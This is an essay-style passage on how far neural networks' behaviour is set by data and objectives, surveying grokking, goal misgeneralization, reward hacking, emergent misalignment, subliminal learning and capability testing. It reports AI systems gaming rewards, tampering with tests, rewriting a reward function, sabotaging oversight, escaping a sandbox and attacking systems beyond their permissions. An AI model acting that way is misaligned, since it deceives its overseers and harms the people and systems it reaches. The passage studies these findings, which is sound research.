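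Unlike a database engine, the network first memorized its training sums and did badly on all others. Much later it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorizing and rotating both fit the training data perfectly, so the data alone didn't determine which one the network used. The optimizer also kept shrinking the weights, much as the third term in AlphaZero's objective does, and this probably favoured rotation because memorizing the sums takes larger weights.

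### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that similar networks often learn another, the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 12 + 2 all equal 2. The points halfway between 8 and 6 and between 9 and 5 both lie towards 7 from the centre, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 lies towards 1. All three points are on the straight line that runs from 1 to 7 through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the line determines the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another.

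The method a network learned depended on its width (the number of units in a layer) and on the strength of its attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input. As Zhong and colleagues varied these settings, the learned method changed sharply from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

It is debatable how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of one more general algorithm. This seems plausible, since both place numbers on circles and combine several circles. But these similarities are broad, and how much detail to ignore depends on what one wants to know.

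Researchers' findings also depend on their tools. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method than networks that learned addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method only looked messier because researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. For example, when divided by 7, 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 4 to get 6. The result, 3⁶ = 729, leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8.

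### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes "36+59=". Some of the model's internal signals estimated the rough size of the answer, at around 92. Others used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these signals produced 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from the many people who have written it down, whereas it learned to add by predicting sums in text. So the data contained an explicit procedure for addition, which the model could recite, but training had given it a different way to add.

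The tracing relies on a simplified substitute for the model, and the researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied only one trained model, so their results don't show whether a second training run with a new seed would produce a model that does addition the same way.

### The evidence that models converge

James Betker (2023) makes the strongest claim on the other side in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post he wrote after almost a year of training image and text models at OpenAI. He had noticed how similar the results of different runs were, and he argues that nearly every model that is large enough and trains for long enough on one dataset "converges to the same point", whatever its architecture or optimizer. In his view, the dataset alone determines the behaviour, so a name like ChatGPT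 refers to a dataset.

In text prediction, average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the source of the data. Two models that both reached that minimum would give the same probabilities for every context that occurs in the source. But contexts that hardly ever occur there barely affect the average error, so two models close to the minimum can still differ on them.

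Betker's observation is therefore compatible with the seed experiments if he was mostly looking at outputs typical of the training data. He gave no measurements, so it is hard to know how similar his models were. The slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found partly supports him, but their copies still differed at the end, even on ordinary text. He is probably closer to right about models trained on very broad data, because fewer requests are unusual for them.

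In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks can develop similar internal representations even when trained on different data. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and comparing these lists shows which inputs it places close together. They reported that as vision models and language models get larger, their patterns of closeness become more alike. A vision model might place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf, and a language model might place the captions of those photographs near each other. The researchers suggested that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms.

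Later work has weakened the claim. Gröger and colleagues retested it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes their challenge as being that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better performance goes with greater similarity only when similarity is measured by how many nearest neighbours two models share. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations line up but objects to the Platonic reading, partly because reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

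*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a difficulty like the one Dretske's account had with streaks and water. Even if signals in two networks rise and fall together on every test image, comparing them can't establish whether either signal stands for streaks, water or both.

Even if models trained on different datasets were confirmed to develop similar representations, this would only partly support the view that data is source code, because what the models share would come from the world those datasets describe. Similar representations also don't ensure similar behaviour. The 100 copies of BERT began with identical pretrained weights, but after further training some could tell who had visited whom in a sentence and others could not.

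### Weights that people wrote

Weights can be set without training. *Tracr* (2023) presents software that compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. It is mainly useful for testing interpretability tools on networks whose workings researchers already know. Its developers don't expect it ever to compile a full language model.

A programmer could in principle set a network's weights by hand to carry out the steps of the Clock algorithm. The result might be very close to the weights that Nanda and colleagues obtained by training, though a person would have specified the rotations only in the hand-set network. So the fact that a system consists of weights can't settle whether someone programmed it.

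### Whether the seed belongs to the program

A defender of the data-as-source-code view can answer the seed experiments by counting the seed and the training settings as part of the program. Two runs with different seeds are then different programs, so it is unsurprising that they may behave differently. People choose the seed as well as the data, and repeating a run exactly, including its rounding, produces the same network.

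This reply is consistent, but it removes most of what made the comparison with source code attractive. A programmer writes a line because of what it does, whereas nobody picked a seed to make BERT confuse the visitor with the visited. D'Amour and colleagues describe behaviour that depends on "choices that are made for convenience", and the seed is the clearest case, like the starting number in the honest lottery.

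The seed can become an instruction if someone selects it for its effects. For example, McCoy and colleagues could have kept the copy that scored 66% on swapped sentences and discarded the other 99. But developers can select only for behaviour they think to test, and a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Someone who chose among the six speech models by their audiobook scores would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

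Settings such as the strength of attention are easier to use as instructions than seeds are, because their effects follow a pattern. Zhong and colleagues mapped which settings tend to produce a Clock and which a Pizza, so an engineer who wants a Clock can choose a setting that is likely to produce it. There is no such map for seeds. Seeds 1234 and 1235 are unrelated despite being consecutive numbers, and the only way to find out what either does is to train the network and test it.

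## Experiments that change the data or the objective

Copies of a network trained on the same data with the same objective can still behave differently. To find out how much control people have through these two choices, researchers also change the data or the objective and check whether the network changes as they intended.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the enemies and reached the right-hand end of the level, but it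 generally ignored the coin.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new circumstances an agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

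To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Their training method also produces a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The reward was for reaching the coin, but one training run had produced two different substitutes for it, moving right in the agent and reaching the wall in the critic.

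The reward was complete, as the objective of winning is in checkers, so running past the coin was an error by the engineers' own rule, even when the coin was in an unusual place. But training couldn't correct the error, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level.

One could say that the engineers gave an ambiguous instruction and the agent followed one reading of it. This fits the remedy, since the agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. But ambiguity doesn't explain every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples, worth 1 point each, while monsters chased it. It lost a point for each collision. Shields earned nothing but destroyed monsters, and they were worth collecting during training because episodes lasted only 25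 steps and monsters were nearly always around. Over 200 steps, the agent tended to destroy all the monsters and then keep collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training data was enough to tell the two goals apart, since it included apples that earned points and shields that didn't. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns, so the model had to request two values before answering. Their prompt also included a plain English instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When they then entered 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It had followed a pattern in the examples, which nobody had meant as an instruction, instead of the written instruction.

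### Badly written orders

An older kind of failure looks similar to an observer. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored higher than human players.

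This is specification gaming: the system does what the reward pays for in a way nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues give an easy way to tell it from goal misgeneralization, which is to look at the score:

| Task | What the reward paid for | What the agent did | Reward it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon | High |
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Reaching the coin | Ran to the end of the level | None when it missed the coin |
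| Apples and monsters, long episodes | Collecting apples | Kept collecting shields | Lower than an agent trained on long episodes |
| Visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order | Visiting them in that order | Followed another player who had the order wrong | Negative |

The reward in CoastRunners contained a familiar kind of programming error. If a payroll program pays overtime from the 30th hour instead of the 40th, it will pay too much, and the fault is in what the programmer wrote. The reward's designers did not think of the lagoon, because a reward scores solutions without describing them, but with hindsight anyone could work out from the scoring rules that circling there would score well.

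CoinRun's reward doesn't need fixing, because nothing in it gives the agent a reason to run past a coin. The behaviour came from the training levels together with whatever in the network and optimizer made "go right" easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suspect that it was easier because it is simpler and because progress to the right gives more frequent feedback than a single coin. If a reward is an order, in the sense that people can consult it to see what counts as obeying, then the CoinRun agent disobeyed a good order, unlike the boat, which obeyed a bad one.

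### Whether a reward is a goal

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as though the trained agent were trying to maximize its reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this mistakes what the number does. (He is an AI safety researcher, unrelated to the philosopher Raymond Turner's work on specifications.)

The arithmetic of a very small agent makes his point clearer. Suppose an agent has one weight, w, and moves right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w) and otherwise left. Under one of the oldest formulas for learning from rewards, called REINFORCE, each move changes the weight by

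step size × reward × slope of the log-probability of that move

For a move to the right, the slope is 1 − p. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. If the agent then moves right and happens to get a coin worth 10, with a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The reward only multiplies a change that makes the agent's last action more likely. Coins don't appear in the formula, and the updated weight gives the agent a stronger tendency to go right.

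Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He gives the example of a robot that is rewarded when a person presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. He thinks the robot would mostly develop habits to do with trash. It would have no particular reason to seize the button, because nothing in its training had strengthened thoughts about the button.

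Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, and they came to care about food and friends. I think this argument is sound as far as it goes, and CoinRun supports it, though the agent there learned a habit cruder than wanting anything.

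Turner's claim is narrower than the title, since a note he added in 2023 limits it to methods of roughly the REINFORCE kind. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the essayist Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. AlphaZero is the natural test case. With enough time, its search would reach finished games and choose moves by their actual results under the rules, whatever its network had learned. But in a real game the search usually stops long before checkmate and relies on the network's estimate, which training shaped in the way Turner describes. How far reward is the goal of such a system therefore probably depends on how much it searches.

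Turner treats a reward as an instruction to the optimizer about how to change the weights, not as an instruction to the finished network to pursue anything. This account fits the formula above and explains why a correct reward gives so little assurance about what an agent like the one in CoinRun will pursue.

### Cheating on coding tests

Developers often train language models to program by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. Models sometimes pass by writing the expected answers into the code. People call this reward hacking, and many took it as proof that Turner was wrong. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he replied that this is specification gaming. The model has found an unintended solution, as the boat did, and need not be optimizing for the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged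 Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. One reader went further, describing OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task" as a checker would judge it, and as tampering with tests in ways that training had never rewarded. Another doubted that it matters much in practice whether a model seeks the reward itself, since a model that does whatever would score highly under an untampered reward causes nearly all the same trouble.

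Behaviour in training can't settle what motivates a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that a model that pursues reward, one with context-dependent habits and one with an arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that such models may act very differently after release.

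Cheating isn't always a sign of a bad reward, either. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reports speculation that well-designed rewards may have trained models to be persistent, and that this persistence then carried over into gaming the tasks users set. The behavior would look like that of the boat in the lagoon, but it would have arisen in the same way as the CoinRun agent's. A developer who saw only the cheating wouldn't know whether to fix the reward or broaden the training tasks.

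In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks, taken from the company's own training, where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, but it also began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users, though neither was rewarded. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the other behaviour largely disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so the wording of the prompts had changed what the model learned from it. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported a milder effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly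 malicious.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar spread earlier in 2025 by changing only the data. They found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected open-ended questions, its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people) about 20% of the time, while the original model's practically never were. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026.

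Others have repeated the experiment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4o's score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points after training on insecure code, and its score on a broader measure of misalignment rose by 13.4 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares four models, each with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code. Alignment, measured from 30 answers to each of the eight questions, fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

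Betley and colleagues' most informative control also used insecure code, but the requests explained that it was for teaching, for example for a class on security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither this version nor secure code produced the effect. In an ordinary program, a comment explaining a line doesn't change what the program does, because the compiler skips it. In this experiment, the explanation apparently determined whether the model became misaligned.

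The control later turned out to be less clean. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version did give misaligned answers when the question itself contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was educational. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions in two ways, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

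| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, asked plainly | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Another of their datasets consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. After training on a version with 20% poisoned fish recipes, GPT-4o behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

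Wang and colleagues studied why fine-tuning a model on bad code or bad advice can make it misaligned in general. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate signals that people can sometimes interpret, to examine GPT-4o. From 2.1 million signals, they selected the 1,000 that had increased most, on average, after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then tested which of these changed the model's behaviour when turned up or down, and narrowed them to ten. The strongest corresponded to a toxic character. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

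Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which each answer earns only a number. A number carries too little information to describe a villainous character, so the model had presumably already learned one, most likely from villains in its pretraining text. They think that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" for this reason. If so, the developers' 6,000 examples selected an existing character more than they described a new one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It reports that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

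The size of the effect varies widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appears late enough in training that stopping earlier would avoid it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparent cure, in which a few good examples erased the misalignment almost at once, largely to differences in the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores shift when a different judge grades the same answers, and that researchers still dispute why such narrow data generalizes so broadly. The basic finding has held up in many replications, but nobody could tell from reading the dataset which models it will misalign, or how badly.

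### A preference hidden in numbers

A person reading the data in the insecure-code experiments could see something wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues used data with no such visible problem. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and found that it generally failed unless the teacher and student came from the same starting model.

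The two-weight network from earlier, which outputs a times its first input plus b times its second, shows why a student's starting weights could matter. Suppose the starting model has a = 3 and b = 0, and someone gives the teacher a "trait" by raising a to 4. The teacher then outputs 4 for the input (1, 1). A student that starts from a = 3, b = 0 outputs 3, and training it to output 4 raises both weights equally, to a = 3.5 and b = 0.5. Its output for (1, 0), an input not used in training, rises from 3 to 3.5, towards the teacher's 4. A student that starts from a = 0, b = 5 outputs 5 for (1, 1), so the same training lowers both weights by 0.5. Its output for (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.5, away from the teacher's.

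The calculation generalizes. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let g be the slope of the output with respect to the weights on some training input. If the student begins from the same starting model, its output differs from the teacher's by about g·Δ, so a step of gradient descent moves it by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The overlap of that step with Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², which is never negative. The step therefore can't move the student against Δ, whatever the training input was about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem. It covers a small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the number-list teachers had only a prompt, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

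The size of the effect varies greatly with the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 lists of numbers each time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. The preference passed best at middling ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and vanished when they trained all the weights. The prompt mattered even more. A student trained with a prompt introducing it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. When the prompt introduced it as Qwen, its real name, it mentioned wolves in 0.9%.

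They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable artifact of the settings. That conclusion may not hold for the OpenAI models, on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training the full weights. If that description is right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

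The result gives Samuel's view some support, since someone put the preference for wolves in the teacher's prompt. But the numbers passed on that preference only to a student with the right starting weights, and apparently only under the right prompt. The people who filtered the lists could inspect every one without finding the preference.

### Putting in what one wants

Developers can also choose data to produce fairly specific results. To give a model a particular belief, they can have another language model write thousands of documents that take the belief for granted, such as news reports, textbook pages and forum posts, and then train the model on them. This is close to what Turing called cheating, which was arranging a machine's experiences so that they build a structure chosen in advance. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning,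 implanted all but the most implausible of the beliefs they tried.

However, the documents may change more than the belief. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions that training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it game tasks more. A developer who only wanted to teach the model what the term means would also have made it more likely to game tasks.

Targeted corrections often need few examples. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests, which would look to a developer like fixing a bug.

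Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar repair. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass as aligned on the standard questions, but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from coding. They had learned from the examples how to behave in similar conversations. A software patch can also treat a symptom and leave the cause, but a programmer can see in the patched code that the cause remains. To find the remaining misalignment in these models, someone had to think of asking for answers in the form of a Python string.

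### Tracing an output to its documents

For a network, the nearest equivalent to finding the faulty line in a program is an influence function, which estimates how the weights, and so the outputs, would change if one more example were in the training data. The exact way to find out is to add the example and train again, which for a large model is far too expensive to do for each document. The estimate uses the slope and curvature of the error at the finished weights instead:

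change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹g

where g is the slope of the new example's error and H describes how the training error curves around the finished weights.

The doubling network has one weight, w, and its error is 2.5(w − 2)², so the trained weight is 2 and the curvature is 5. A new example, "input 1 gives 5", counted as heavily as each of the other two, adds ½(w − 5)² to the error. The slope of this added term at w = 2 is −3, so the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 3/5, to 2.6. Retraining on all three examples gives 2.5. The estimate is a little too high because the formula assumes that the new example changes the weight only slightly.

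A model with billions of weights has a table H with billions of rows and columns, which nobody can invert exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that worked for models of up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the influential passages were more abstractly related to the output, and a passage in one language could influence output in another. Oddly, influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order, even where a human reader would say that both orders state the same fact. For example, a passage that names a person and then her job may help the model get from her name to her job, but do almost nothing to help it get from the job to her name.

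Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied which training documents most influenced a language model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they usually didn't, but showed how to solve similar problems. The same documents tended to help with many questions of one kind. If that is right, there may be no single document from which a model learned to do a particular sum.

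It is unclear how far such estimates can be trusted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. One reason is error in the approximation, and another is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum, which the formula assumes. The third reason, which they regard as more fundamental, is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour, so even an accurate estimate of the change in weights may predict behaviour poorly.

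A programmer who suspects a line of code can delete it and rerun the program within seconds. The developer of a language model gets a ranking of documents, and checking it properly would mean repeating a training run that may have taken months. The ranking may also lead to something she can't interpret. Nief and colleagues recount that Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to the digits where the teacher's prediction differed from the student's, and that leaving these digits out of the fine-tuning removed the effect. Schrodi's group found them by comparing the two models' predictions, because no one could have identified them by reading the numbers.

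## How well developers predict and explain what they have trained

The developers of a large language model usually can't say which documents made it behave as it does. Programmers who write every line by hand also get surprises, so the developers' ignorance doesn't prove that nobody programmed the model, though many people treat it as proof.

### A bug that lasted nine years

In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library failed on very long lists. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. To find the middle, Bloch's program, like most, added the positions of the two ends and halved the sum. An ordinary Java integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a larger sum wraps round to a negative number and the program looks for an entry that doesn't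 exist. The bug had been in the library for about nine years. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same mistake in a program that Bentley had proved correct.

So surprise alone proves nothing. But once the program had crashed on a long enough list, a programmer could identify the faulty line, explain the arithmetic error and fix it without changing anything else. A careful enough reader could have predicted the crash from the code on the day Bloch wrote it.

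A better test of whether people ordered a behaviour is whether anyone could say beforehand, or work out afterwards, which instruction produced it. This test gives evidence but not proof. The composer who hid her symphonies in an algorithm and then died had still put them there, although nobody could explain the output. Failing to find an instruction is stronger evidence that none was given if the search was thorough and the people who supposedly gave it are available to ask, as the developers of today's models are.

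### What scaling laws forecast

Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text on average. They measure this by the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (word or fragment of a word) that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the loss of many models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

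N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, and doubling both lowers it to about 1.89. A later re-analysis disputed the fitted numbers but not the formula's general shape. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had accurately forecast the model's loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with 10,000 times less computation.

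The formula has no term for arithmetic or any other particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires addition, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0. The model has learned addition perfectly, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0002. That is less than 1/200 of the gain from doubling the weights and data, so a developer who watched only the average would never notice.

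### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". On one test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix. If Wei, Tay and colleagues are right, developers can't foresee some of the abilities they will get by training a larger model in the same way.

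Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers grade the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting each digit right improves steadily, the score does this:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
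| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model can seem unable to do sums and then suddenly able. Schaeffer and his co-authors regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, and the improvement was gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests came from just two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that any pass mark can make a smoothly rising score look like a sudden jump.

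I think the reply succeeds against many of the original graphs, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer's group never told people to stop using all-or-nothing scores. Someone who asks for a bank balance, for example, wants every digit right. A forecaster also has to pick the smooth measure before the large model exists and know how to convert it into the score people care about. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that even multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, because they depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option as well as the right one.

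The dispute now concerns smooth measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a proposal to compare models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time.

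Some of this evidence concerns changes within a single training run, and some concerns very small models. Wei's claim compared models of different sizes, and a jump halfway through one run doesn't show that there is a jump between sizes. Others doubt that there are many separate abilities to explain. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions an argument that these abilities mostly reflect a predictable improvement in using the examples in a prompt, together with later training in following instructions.

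Lovelace's objection depends more on whether developers can derive a particular ability from the data and objective before training than on whether the ability appears suddenly. A hand-written sorting program can fail every test until its author types the last line and then pass them all, yet nobody thinks the program originated sorting. An ability that nobody asked for may also improve smoothly. At present, developers mostly predict abilities by extrapolating from earlier models, and then test the new one.

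### Finding dangerous abilities by testing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling models that could do severe harm. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level.

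OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes how the company concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, and in the operating system it went from an unprivileged account to full control.

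Manufacturers of ordinary products also test them, but an aircraft maker that bends a wing until it breaks is checking a breaking load its engineers have already calculated. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February, and from that trend it presumably expected Astra to be better. But it could not compute from the training set that Astra would cross the threshold, so it had to train the model and test it.

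Tests also cover only the behavior their makers think to check. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in an earlier evaluation, during which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test shows whether a model that can't easily solve its task will attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Both tests measured whether models exceed their permissions, yet they ranked the two models in opposite orders.

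### "Grown more than they are built"

Developers often describe their work as something other than programming. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that people need to understand the inside of AI systems. He repeated a saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, who helped found interpretability research, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei wrote that if a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarizes a financial document, its developers don't know in any precise way why it picks one word over another.

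A footnote in the essay explains how AI developers resemble gardeners. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where a plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, AI developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from those.

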